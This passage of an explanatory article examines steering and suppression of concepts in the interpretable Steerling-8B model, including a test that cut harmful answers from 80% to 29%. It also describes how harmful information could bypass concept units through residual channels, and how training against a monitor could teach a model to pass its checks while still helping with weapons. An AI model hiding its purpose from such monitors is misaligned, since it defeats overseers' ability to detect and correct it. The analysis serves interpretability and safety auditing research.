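| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, but its overall score is about the same as that of describing the concept in the prompt. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

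In the pretrained model, the units for about a third of the concepts stayed near zero at every steering strength, even though the team was adding those concepts' own directions to the internal state. This is possible because the network that reads a concept from h is separate from the direction that the concept adds to the output. Whatever remained of the added direction in h must then have gone into û or ε, and from there to the logits, bypassing the concepts' units. This shows that a concept's own direction can be present in h while its unit reads close to zero, but not that any real prompt has the same effect, because the steered state was artificial.

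Madsen and colleagues responded by including steering in mid-training. One added loss trains the unit to read 1 wherever they inject its direction, and another makes words typical of the concept more likely. In a test on 10 billion tokens, this raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely affected benchmark scores. The training should make units more sensitive to their own directions, which is useful to an overseer. But it uses injected directions, and the network may represent a disguised weapon request quite differently.

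Steering also depends on how the transformer's nonlinear layers process the added direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers other language models towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Steerling-8B is linear by construction only from h to the logits, so an overseer who steers in earlier layers can't assume that doubling the strength will produce twice as much of the same concept.

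### Suppressing a concept or a harmful answer

Suppression in the technical report combines two operations. The first subtracts the concept's direction in the transformer's layers. The second lowers the logits of the tokens that the direction favours:

ℓ_v → ℓ_v − a · max(0, e_cᵀW_v)

Here e_c is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and a is the suppression strength. The maximum is there because plain subtraction also makes unrelated tokens more likely. Subtracting a concept for publishing, for instance, made "problem" and "breakpoint" more likely.

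Neither operation relies on the concept unit. The second would make the word "explosive" less likely even if the unit's value had been 0 all along. Suppression is more robust as a result, because it can act on information that has bypassed the unit, but its success isn't evidence that the information went through the unit. The model could also still describe a device in words that the direction doesn't make more likely.

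Nguyen describes a more informative intervention, which removes a concept's contribution directly at the concept layer. In the example, a prompt describes a landlord who refuses to return a deposit, and the intervention is meant to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law. Doing the same for weapon requests, with û and ε held fixed, would test whether the unit controls the behaviour.

Guide Labs tested the model on harmful prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. The company then suppressed the concepts responsible, or replaced the prompt's concept activations with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". Harmful answers fell to 29%, a lower rate than that of a similarly sized Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

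This is a substantial reduction for a method that needs no retraining, and it shows that concept activations can affect whether the model helps. But because the method replaces the whole pattern of activations, it can't show which concept represented the user's purpose. Copying a refusal's pattern would presumably also make the model refuse to give a cake recipe, so someone first has to decide which prompts are dangerous. If that decision relies on the weapon unit, requests that the unit misses won't have their activations replaced.

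More than a third of the harmful answers (29 of 80) remained. Some may have come from information in û or ε, and others from labelled concepts that Guide Labs didn't suppress. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The company says that it has only begun to stress-test the method and that the method's effectiveness depends on the quality of the concepts. An auditor could take the prompts that still produced harmful answers and replace their û and ε with those from matched harmless prompts. If the answers became harmless, information bypassing the labelled concepts through û or ε would be the likelier explanation.

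### Do the trained concepts drive decisions?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training units to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool that monitors it. The model may then learn to pass the monitor's checks without changing its behaviour.

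The architecture provides a partial answer. Every active labelled concept adds k_i K_iᵀW_y to the logit of y, so its direct effect on the output can be calculated. Concepts have no such effect in networks that predict concepts and outputs side by side. The concept loss also trains units to match labels on existing text, and it doesn't reward the model for keeping the weapon unit's activation low while writing something dangerous.

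The objection still matters, because an effect can be exact but tiny, like the 2.5% in the invented example. A concept may also reflect an outcome that earlier layers have already determined. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers only specific questions about attribution, and they acknowledge that a unit labelled "sports" could also encode gender while its numerical contribution remained correct.

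Experiments could settle much of this, especially swapping residuals in both directions and training nonlinear probes on û and ε together with the other concept units. No one outside Guide Labs appears to have published such tests on Steerling-8B. The company has since fine-tuned a version to follow instructions, which would need its own tests because fine-tuning can change how the final layer uses each part.

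Later training could also make the forum's concern more pressing. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future reward objectives could target the concepts a model uses to make decisions, as well as its output. If a developer penalised the model whenever its weapon unit was active, the model could learn to avoid the penalty by no longer helping with weapons, or by continuing to help while encoding the user's purpose in û or ε, where the penalty doesn't apply.
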